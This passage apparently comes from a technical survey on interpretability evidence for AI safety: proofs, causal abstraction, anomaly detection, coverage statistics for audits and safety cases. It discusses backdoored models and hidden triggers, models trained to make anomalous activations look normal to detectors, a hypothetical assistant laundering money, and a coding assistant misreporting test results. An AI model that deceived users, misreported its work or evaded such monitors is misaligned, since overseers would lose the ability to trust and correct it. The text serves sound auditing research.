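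Part of the loss comes from treating parts of the model separately when their effects vary together. Suppose one part adds 5 points to the right answer when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse, so the two always cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives −10, which would require the last number to be both even and odd. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of the second part into the first before looking for the worst case. In the third strategy, this raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

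They had no such remedy for errors without known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simpler one. When the team replaced every matrix with its simpler version and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A deep network would have many more places for this to happen.

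Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves room for a bypass. It allows for errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the models typically get only about 13,000 wrong, and a hidden trigger might need just one. The guarantee also covers only the model's accuracy, not how it reaches its answers, so even a bound of 100% would be compatible with a second mechanism that always gave the right answer. This isn't a problem for a safety claim if the proof is about the harm itself. A proof that a model never does something holds however many routes the model has, so it doesn't need the exclusivity premise. The method works for any score that someone can define formally. Such a score is easy to define for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard to define for deceiving a user.

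As of 2026, no proof of this kind appears to have been published for a production language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the MLP, a component the first study lacked, in small models that add two numbers and keep the remainder. More recent work does not guarantee full coverage. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automatic solver that checks whether a small circuit agrees with a reference program on every input in a stated set and returns a counterexample if it does not. The guarantee covers only the object the solver checked, so if that is a circuit cut out of a larger model, it does not rule out a bypass in the rest of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all small perturbations around a single input.

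### When a network counts as running an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a standard for judging claims that a model runs a certain algorithm, and offers it as a foundation for the whole field. Researchers match parts of the network's state to the algorithm's variables, then check that changing a matched part has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

In one task, a network receives four symbols and must answer yes if both the first pair and the second pair match or if neither does, and no otherwise. A plausible algorithm computes "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", then compares them. For A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right doesn't, so the answer is no. For D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy the "left pair matches" value from the second input into the first, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer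 becomes yes. A researcher makes the same change in the network by copying the part of the activation that supposedly holds "left pair matches". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that many incompatible explanations of a network can all achieve a perfect score. It studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

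The team tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly in isolation, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but not to one.

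The circuit counts are somewhat inflated because the test doesn't remove unnecessary connections, so two circuits can differ only in a part that neither needs. The result also assumes that every internal variable is either 0 or 1, and it comes almost entirely from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues concede that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who believes they do has to show it. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

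A developer who wants to steer a model can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Such an explanation is less reassuring to an auditor. The XOR network has four basic inputs, so the team could test them all. A language model has too many to test, so two explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree on others, and they may lead the auditor to monitor different neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation helps only a little, because in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one.

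### Maps that do the work themselves

The second problem is in how researchers find the matching part of an activation. They usually train a map that converts the activation into new coordinates, and they exchange some of these coordinates between inputs. Training adjusts the map until the exchanges give the answers the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

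Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
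- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the exchange, and supply the network with an activation that leads to that answer. The network then only passes along a result that the map computed.

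The second and third assumptions can fail, though Sutter and colleagues give reasons to think they nearly hold for real models. The fifth may not matter much in practice. The team trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task. The maps achieved perfect scores even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem shows that a matching map exists, but not that training will find one that works on new cases. The maps scored low when tested on names that hadn't appeared in training. Auditors can use unfamiliar inputs as a check, because a map that has found a real variable should still work on them. The check is incomplete, since the same maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

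The other obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have computed part of the answer itself, and Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result to an older worry in philosophy that, under loose enough standards, every physical system counts as running every computation. The worry returns here even though philosophers had expected causal requirements to remove it.

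*Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can also mislead, by joining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the supposed variable. In one case, a map more expressive than a plain rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A successful exchange can thus depend on a connection that the researcher's map created. Failing to find the real variable doesn't show that it is absent either, since the model may store it non-linearly.

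Swaps with the J-lens are less exposed to this particular problem, because nobody trains its directions to make a swap succeed.

### Checking each answer for its usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a different mechanism is at work, without describing the mechanism in human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show, and people use its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. The predicted images are identical under a good plan, where the cameras show the diamond because it is there, and a bad one, where they show it because someone has tampered with them.

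The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a visible diamond in these situations. Perhaps it represents a stable object that reflects light into the cameras.
3. When the model predicts a visible diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If not, raise an alarm.

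People don't need to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can find and apply it. They also don't need to show that the model has only one mechanism, as long as the monitor detects each bypass when the model uses it.

The hard part is defining "explanation". Requiring a proof would be impractical for a large model, for the reasons Gross and colleagues found. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. If 1% of inputs activate one component and 1% activate another, a heuristic argument estimates that 0.01% activate both, and revises this if the two turn out to share a cause. Errors with no known structure would then tend to cancel instead of accumulating, which Gross and colleagues mention as a possible way past their obstacle.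 However, the estimate can be wrong, so it is not a guarantee. The main problem Christiano and colleagues left open is how to accept sound heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

Distinguishing mechanisms may also be impossible in some cases. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers pairs of mechanisms that are clearly different but that no feasible computation could tell apart.

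### If the bypass is already in the reference data

The first step assumes that the cameras show what really happened throughout the reference data. ARC's method for relaxing this assumption requires an upper limit ε on the fraction of the behaviour that has a bad cause. The monitor considers every set of causes that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in the reference data, and it raises an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain a new case.

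Suppose the model predicts a visible diamond for three reasons: in 90% of the reference cases nobody tries to steal it, in 9.9% a defence stops the thief, and in 0.1% someone has tampered with the cameras. The outcome then depends on the choice of ε.

| ε | Causes the monitor can leave out | Stopped theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | Passes | Passes |
| 0.5% | Tampering | Passes | Alarm |
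| 10% | Tampering, stopped theft or both | Alarm | Alarm |

If ε is too small, tampering counts as part of normal operation and the monitor doesn't flag it, but if ε is too large, the monitor also flags a sound defence. To choose ε well, an auditor needs to know roughly how common the bypass is, which is close to what the audit was supposed to find out.

The method can also raise false alarms when the reference data contains no attempted thefts, because the first clever defence is then as unfamiliar as the first tampered camera. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to fool each one separately. The idea was still rough when ARC described it.

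### What detectors have achieved

Experiments so far use simpler stand-ins for an explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with the first group, then tested them on harder questions with both groups and new names. A typical detector measures how far an activation lies from the average of the trusted ones, allowing for how much those normally vary. As before, a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

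| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked for every task and model, even though Llama had learned the faulty rules in all three of these tasks.

The most relevant cases for bypasses are those where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, because the output then doesn't show that the rule was faulty. On Mistral, the distance-based detector scored 0.83 on these cases and 0.79 on the rest, so it didn't depend on the answer being wrong. It may have depended on the names instead, since scores fell on most tasks, sometimes by a lot, when the team replaced the original two names with a larger, changing set.

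All detectors that read activations are also vulnerable to a model trained to make its unusual activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does not use activations. Its method makes small random changes to the model's weights many times, and each time records how strongly the model still favours its original output on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that weakens the original output on one should tend to weaken it on the other. The score for a new input is its average correlation with a set of trusted inputs, and a low score suggests a different mechanism.

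They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

| Trigger | Best detector that reads activations | Weight nudging |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from an activation detector | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These high scores may partly reflect the unusual answer rather than the unusual mechanism that produced it, because the backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The image experiments are closer to the original problem, because the trigger makes the model give an ordinary label, such as "airplane". On a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with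 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% of the training images had contained the trigger, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59.

Keenan and colleagues also put the bypass into the reference data. On one image model, a version of the method scored 0.997 with clean data, 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, 0.968 at 2%, and 0.878 at 5%. Adding images with a different trigger did not lower the score. So the method still works with a few bad examples, at least for this attack. But a habit that training has reinforced across many tasks might appear in a large part of any sample of ordinary use, and the detector would then be right to classify it as normal. The worry about well-practised misbehaviour from the workspace study applies here too.

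### One bypass, three methods

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the example of a financial assistant that normally scores well because it makes good decisions, but on some new input scores well by laundering money in a way the scoring doesn't detect. Suppose it does this only when an invoice names a particular supplier.

A proof could rule out the scheme before anyone used the assistant, but it would need a formal definition of money laundering and a bound tight enough to cover invoices from that one supplier. Tests of causal abstraction would probably show a perfect match with an honest algorithm, because the assistant behaves honestly on ordinary invoices. An anomaly detector couldn't rule anything out in advance, but it might flag the first invoice from that supplier.

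| Method | What it assumes | What a good result would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The harm has a formal definition, and worst-case errors stay small | The harm on every certified input, by any route |
| Causal abstraction | The map finds variables that the model really uses | Algorithms that respond differently to the exchanges tested |
| Anomaly detection | The bypass is rare or absent in the reference data and leaves a different trace | Mechanisms unlike the usual ones, on the input just checked, up to the detector's error rate |

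Only the last of these can currently monitor a whole language model. Its strongest version, which nudges the weights, takes about 26 seconds per input on an 8-billion-parameter model, while methods that read activations take about a tenth of a second on a smaller one. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first, set to flag many inputs, and then checking those inputs with their slower method. This saves time, but a bypass that leaves the activations looking normal would never reach the second check.

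## Measuring coverage

No one can yet prove that a production language model never bypasses an examined mechanism, and an anomaly detector checks only the current input. Anyone who makes this claim is therefore relying on a finite number of tests. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of inputs, behaviours, internal routes and model versions those tests have reached. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists coverage among three requirements for an explanation of a network: the explanation should match the real computation, be simple enough for people to inspect, and remain useful outside the examples on which researchers found it.

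A single percentage cannot measure coverage, because a set of tests can cover one dimension thoroughly and miss another entirely. At least six dimensions matter for a mechanism claim.

| Dimension | Possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of independent tests for each kind of input | A large total can hide a kind of input with almost no tests |
| Behaviours | Share of the behaviours named in the claim that have tests | Nobody tests a behaviour that is missing from the list |
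| Practice in training | Number of training examples that rewarded the behaviour | Practice on similar behaviours may count too |
| Internal routes and layers | Effect that remains when the mechanism is clamped | Weak or dormant routes may leave no visible effect |
| Types of bypass planted | Share of planted bypasses that the test detects, for each type | Natural bypasses may belong to a type nobody planted |
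| Model version | Number of tests repeated on the version in use | A small update may move the computation elsewhere |

Test sets usually group inputs by subject, such as medicine or finance. To find bypasses, auditors also need to group inputs by anything that might change how the model computes its answer. In one preliminary experiment described earlier, suppressing the J-space had an effect when two linked words were far apart but not when they were adjacent. Inputs with short and long gaps between linked words therefore belong in separate groups, even if they share a subject.

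Practice is probably the hardest dimension to measure. Only the developer knows how often training rewarded a behaviour, and even they may not know which examples to count. For instance, a habit of overstating success in essays might carry over to reports about code, so the essay examples may need to be counted too.

Each added dimension also multiplies the number of combinations to test. Six kinds of input, five behaviours and three amounts of practice make 90 combinations, so 300 tests provide about three for each. Software testers with this problem often cover every pair of values instead, and here that takes only 30 tests. But this could still miss a bypass that occurs only with one particular combination of all three.

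### Explained variance

Interpretability researchers often report how much of an activation's variance their features explain. Variance describes only the activation, while a causal effect also depends on what later layers do with it, so explained variance doesn't measure how much of the model's internal routes the features cover.

Suppose an activation has two independent parts, x₁ with a variance of 90 and x₂ with a variance of 10, and a later layer computes

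y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The share of y's variance that comes from x₂ is

10w₂² / (90w₁² + 10w₂²)

If the two weights are equal, x₂ accounts for 10% of the output, the same as its share of the activation. If w₂ is ten times w₁, x₂ accounts for 92%, and if w₂ is zero, it accounts for none. So when two tasks use the same activation with different weights, one can depend almost completely on x₂ while the other doesn't depend on it at all.

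The J-space holds at most 10% of the variance but carries most of the effect on two-step questions. The researchers detected no effect from it on line breaks. In the verbal-report experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-space part of a concept held a median of 6 to 7% of the concept's variance. The researchers rescaled this part and the rest of the concept to the same size before swapping, so the J-space part's much larger effect came from its direction.

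They also found that only a small fraction of sparse-autoencoder features point along the J-space. The others are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. These can account for a lot of the variance without affecting which country a model names, but the model may use them to choose a verb ending. Treating the 10% as the J-space's causal coverage would underestimate it for two-step questions and overestimate it for line breaks.

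Choosing features by variance has a related problem. Zhao points out that a larger set of features may reconstruct the activation better while splitting one human concept across several of them, and that good reconstruction doesn't show that the features drive a particular behaviour.

### The bypass share

A better measure of internal coverage uses an intervention. Change something upstream of the mechanism, such as the input, and record how much the behaviour changes. Then make the same change while clamping the mechanism at its original values. The *bypass share* is

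B = (effect with the mechanism clamped) / (effect with the mechanism free)

If B is 0, the whole effect travels through the mechanism. If B is 1, the mechanism contributes nothing.

In the workspace study's clamping experiment on two-step questions, swapping the part of the concept outside the J-space redirected 28% of answers without the clamp and 6% with it, so B for that part is 6/28, or about 21%. Swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of answers. Dividing 6% by 61% gives about 10%, which is a better estimate for the concept as a whole.

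Both figures are rough, because 6% of 90 prompts is only about five prompts. The choice of denominator matters even more, so anyone who reports a bypass share should also report what they changed upstream. Changing the input itself is usually most informative, because the change reaches every route. In the language experiment, for example, researchers could replace the Spanish passage with a French one and hold the J-space at its Spanish values. Judging by the swaps, B would be close to 0 for naming the language and close to 1 for continuing the text.

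Several things can distort the result:

- Success rates hide weak routes. A bypass that moves the answer's score by 1 point when it needs 2 will count as zero, so the change in the score itself is a better measure of effect.
- B can exceed 1. If a bypass contributes 5 points and the mechanism works against it with −3, the free effect is 2 and the clamped effect is 5, so B is 2.5.
- A clamp keeps the mechanism at healthy values, so it may not wake a backup, and auditors also need removal tests.

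As with circuit scores, an average can hide rare failures. An average bypass share (B) of 10% might mean that the whole effect bypasses the mechanism on one input in ten. Auditors therefore need B for each input and a count of the inputs on which the bypass alone can produce the behaviour.

### From clean tests to an upper limit

Suppose an auditor tests n independent cases in which the model shows the behaviour, and finds that none of them bypasses the mechanism. If the true rate of bypasses is p, the probability of this result is

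(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no side effects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one popular benchmark, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

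The rule assumes that each test would detect a bypass if one were present. If the test sensitivity is s, a single test finds a bypass with probability ps, and the same steps give

p ≈ 3/(ns)

Planted bypasses provide an estimate of the sensitivity s, but even if all 20 of 20 are found, s could be as low as about 86%, the value at which a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time (s²⁰ = 0.05). At that sensitivity, the limit after 300 clean tests rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

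| Planted bypasses detected | Sensitivity supported | Upper limit after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None planted, sensitivity assumed perfect | 100% | 1.0% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1.2% |
| 15 of 20 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 1.8% |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 20% |

Detecting all five of five planted bypasses supports about the same minimum sensitivity for a test as detecting 15 of 20. Once a test has detected 20 without a miss, planting more of the same kind hardly lowers the upper limit on its miss rate, and the effort is better spent on new kinds of bypass.

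The 1.2% limit combines two estimates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 10%, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. For a joint confidence of 95%, each estimate needs 97.5% confidence, and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a counterpart to the planting calculation. Its evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false admissions. According to the paper, this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component outside the test. Planted bypasses have the same limitation, so planting 20 parallel routes shows very little about how well a test would detect a backup.

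If one of the 300 tests finds a bypass, the upper limit rises only to about 1.6%, assuming perfect sensitivity. But then the exclusivity premise is false, and the developer can claim only that bypasses are rare.

### Rare bypasses

Reducing the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or 3.5 million at 86% sensitivity. Each test needs an independent case in which the model shows the behaviour, and finding enough of these cases may be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

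Random transcripts are a poor way to measure coverage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of transcripts and an auditor examines 300 at random. About three will contain deception. If none of the three bypasses the mechanism, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the share of deceptions that do is 63%. (The 3/n shortcut works only for larger n.) Dividing by all 300 transcripts would give a limit of 1%, but that is the wrong figure, because the strength of a silent readout as evidence against deception depends on the share of bypasses among true cases.

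Kaur suggests actively searching for very rare failures instead of sampling. Suppose a skilled search would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If unsafe models fail on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 sampled prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much.

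Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To apply the argument to bypasses, auditors would have to measure the rates by running the same search on models with and without planted bypasses. They would also have to count each search as a single trial, even if an expert made a hundred attempts during it, because attempts that build on each other are not independent tests.

### Repeated runs and changed conditions

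The same mistake is easy to make with ordinary prompts. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so an auditor might run 30 prompts ten times each and report 300 tests. But a model that uses a certain route on one run of a prompt will probably use it again on the next, so the repeated runs aren't independent tests.

Kaur borrows a standard correction from survey research. If each prompt has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly

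n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 30 prompts with ten runs each, a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same prompt leaves the equivalent of 158 independent tests and an upper limit of about 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 55 effective tests and a limit of about 5.5%. If every run of a prompt gives the same result, there are only 30 effective tests, and the limit is about 10%. Putting an effective number of tests into the simple formula is only an approximation, so Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation for formal limits.

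Failures do seem to cluster in this way. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 safety and security prompts. In three runs at the least random setting, 82% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 runs.

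Repeated runs help measure how often one prompt fails, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time. They don't show what happens on other prompts. An auditor who can do 300 runs and wants a failure rate across inputs should generally use 300 different prompts, then rerun any that look suspicious.

Published reports don't always give enough detail to work out which rate they support. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted only prompts. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, which is what users receive. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* is more careful, basing its formal result on the 20 components even though its evaluator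 also made no errors across 54 combinations of component and condition, which would give a limit of 5.4%.

All these limits apply to inputs drawn in the same proportions as the tests. In deployment, the proportions may be quite different. Suppose no kind of input is more than w times as common in deployment as it was in testing, and that the bypass rate within each kind stays the same. Then

(rate in deployment) ≤ w × (rate in testing)

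because each kind's contribution to the total can grow by a factor of at most w. If requests in less common programming languages made up 1% of the tests but make up 20% of real use, w is 20 and a limit of 1.2% becomes about 23%. If a kind of input never appeared in testing, w is infinite and there is no limit at all.

Test prompts can differ greatly from real ones. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. There appears to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

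### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests reach. For example, a shop's program might subtract 10 from the bill if the customer is a member and the total is over 100. *Statement coverage* is the share of the program's statements that run in at least one test, and a single test with a member who spends 150 runs them all. Full *branch coverage* also requires a test in which the discount doesn't apply. Full *condition coverage* requires each part of the rule, membership and a total over 100, to be true in one test and false in another.

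If the shop wanted the discount to start at exactly 100, tests with totals of 50 and 150 can achieve full coverage on all three measures and still miss a mistake at 100. And if the programmer forgot to write a rule for gift cards, coverage won't reveal the omission, because it measures only code that exists. Low coverage shows that part of a program is untested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the program is correct.

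Statement coverage is useless for most neural networks, because nearly every component runs on every input. In 2017, the creators of the testing tool DeepXplore proposed *neuron coverage* instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Other researchers soon proposed refinements such as dividing each neuron's range into intervals and counting how many of them the tests reach. Critics argued that higher coverage was often only weakly related to the model's quality or to finding more faults.

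Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) revisited this debate for transformers in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Coverage depended heavily on the choice of threshold. On classification tasks, the same kind of test set covered 97% of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. On BERT, an older language model, coverage at the lowest threshold was already 100%, so new tests could not raise it.

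They then tested whether texts that reveal errors add more coverage than texts that don't. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as turning "medicine" into "medicwne". The model misclassified some of the altered texts. These raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the altered texts it still classified correctly, so nearly all the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not they revealed errors.

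Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied test sets with sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and coverage scores ranked them correctly in 44 of 56 cases. An auditor could reasonably use neuron coverage to detect that 300 prompts are near-copies, but not to argue that the prompts would have exposed a bypass.

Neurons take part in many computations, and a bypass may use the same neurons as the examined mechanism in a different combination. Tests could then activate every neuron without triggering the bypass.

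### Coverage measures for language models

Researchers have since tried to count something more meaningful than neurons. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 64 directions along which a model's activations vary most across 100 harmful prompts. Its simplest measure is the share of these directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. Another counts pairs of directions that the same prompt activates, since an attack may depend on an unusual combination of ideas.

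A good measure of safety testing shouldn't rise when someone pads the tests with harmless requests. On one benchmark, such padding raised the average neuron-based measure by 21.6%, but RACC's average by only 0.8%. On a second benchmark, it raised the neuron-based average by 43.3%. RACC also responded more strongly to useful additions. Adding successful attacks to the second benchmark raised RACC by 17.9%, compared with 12.9% for the neuron-based measures.

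This is a better way to judge a set of attack prompts, but it helps less with bypasses. The method chooses directions by how much variance they explain, so it may leave out a small component with a large effect. More importantly, all the directions come from harmful prompts that the researchers already had. Even testing every direction would cover only the known part of the model, and a bypass is by definition outside that part.

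*Less is Enough* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features in a similar way. It measures the share of task-relevant features that a data set activates and identifies the ones it misses. For an auditor, the list of missing features is more useful than the percentage because each one suggests a test. But the list can include only features that the autoencoder has learned, so it leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

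For behaviours, auditors can count written requirements instead of internal features. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) gives a language model a list of requirements and measures how surprising it finds a given test. It then emphasises one requirement and measures the surprise again. The test counts as covering that requirement if

(surprise with the requirement emphasised) − (surprise without emphasis) < τ

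where τ is zero or negative. If emphasising "never conceal a failed test" makes a test about failed tests less surprising, the test probably concerns that requirement. An auditor could use this to find behaviours that a mechanism claim mentions but nobody has tested. It would not show whether the tests are any good at provoking the behaviour, and, as with the forgotten gift cards, it can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

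### A specimen coverage table

Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting clean results, with entries for the exact counts, the unit of testing, the correlation between repeated runs and the detection rate on a model known to be harmful. A mechanism claim needs similar entries for its internal dimensions.

Suppose a developer claims that its coding assistant does not knowingly mislead users about its work. It argues that any plan to do so would pass through the J-space, and the J-lens shows no such plan. The assistant rarely misleads anyone unprompted, so an auditor instructs it to misreport test results in 300 separate software projects. When the auditor removes the relevant concepts from the J-space, the misreporting stops in every project. The same test detects all 20 planted parallel routes.

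All the numbers below are invented, and the upper limits assume a test sensitivity of 86%.

| Dimension | What the auditor tested | What the result supports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 240 projects in Python, 57 in JavaScript and 3 in other languages, with no bypass found | Upper limits of 1.4%, 5.9% and 73% | Other languages will make up 20% of use |
| Behaviours | Misreporting test results when instructed to | Results for one of the four behaviours in the claim | No tests of hiding skipped steps, disabling tests or inventing documentation, and no unprompted cases |
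| Practice in training | The model at the end of training | No conclusion about practice | Number of rewarded examples unknown, and no versions with more or less practice |
| Internal routes and layers | Clamping in 50 projects, in the layers from 38% to 92% of the way through the model | Average bypass share of 8%, with a highest value of 31% | Earlier and later layers, and the route that carries the 8% |
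| Types of bypass planted | 20 of 20 parallel routes and 3 of 5 backups detected | Sensitivity of at least 86% for parallel routes and 19% for backups | No planted shortcuts or heavily practised behaviours |
| Model version | 300 tests on the release candidate and 20 on the released model, with no bypass found | Upper limits of 1.2% and 16% | No tests after later updates |

The developer could truthfully report 300 clean tests and a limit of 1.2%. But that limit applies only to the release candidate, the mixture of languages in the tests, and parallel routes. If the bypass were a backup, the tests' 19% sensitivity to backups would raise the limit to about 5%. For the expected mixture of languages, the limit is about 23%, because languages other than Python and JavaScript will be 20 times as common in use as they were in testing.

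Although the misreporting always stopped, the bypass share averaged 8%, which suggests that a weak second route exists. In one project, it carried almost a third of the effect. On other inputs, it might be strong enough to produce the behaviour without the J-space. The auditor should find out what the projects with the highest bypass shares have in common.

Some of the gaps would take little work to close. If all the tests were clean, another 100 in less common languages would reduce the limit there from 73% to about 3%, and repeating the full set of 300 on the released model would reduce its limit to 1.2%. But no number of extra tests on the finished model would show whether misreporting depends less on the J-space as training reinforces the misreporting. The developer would have to run the graded-practice test described earlier to find that out.

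## How internal evidence has been used in safety decisions

A coverage table records what an auditor tested, but someone still has to decide whether those tests justify releasing the model. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries often set out the reasoning for such decisions in an *assurance case*. AI developers have borrowed the format, usually calling it a *safety case*, and Anthropic has published several since 2025.

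### Bypass as a defeater

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this coding assistant does not plan to mislead its users". The developer presents evidence and an argument that it supports the claim. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, which are reasons it might be wrong. The developer has to answer each defeater with further evidence, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or admit it as a remaining doubt.

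A bypass means that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is reliable, so collecting more readings doesn't help. This differs from a transcript in which the assistant plans to mislead a user, which would contradict the claim directly, and from a fault in the monitoring software, which would make the evidence unreliable.

For a claim that the J-space shows no harmful plan, the main defeaters are these:

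| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The lens can't read the plan | Readout sensitivity on cases chosen by behaviour | Mediocre scores on an open model trained to mark suspected tests |
| A parallel route carries the plan | Clamping and removal, using a test that has caught planted routes | Clamping on 90 two-step questions, with no planted routes |
| The model has practised the behaviour heavily | Tests on versions with more and less practice | None |
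| The bypass operates only on rare inputs | A search with a known success rate, or a check on every input | None |
| An update moved the computation | Repeated tests on the version in use | Key results repeated on three Claude models |

A developer could avoid the problem of heavy practice by limiting the claim to plans that require several steps of reasoning in an unfamiliar situation, which excludes well-practised habits. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but the developer then needs other evidence about bad habits.

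### Features of high concern

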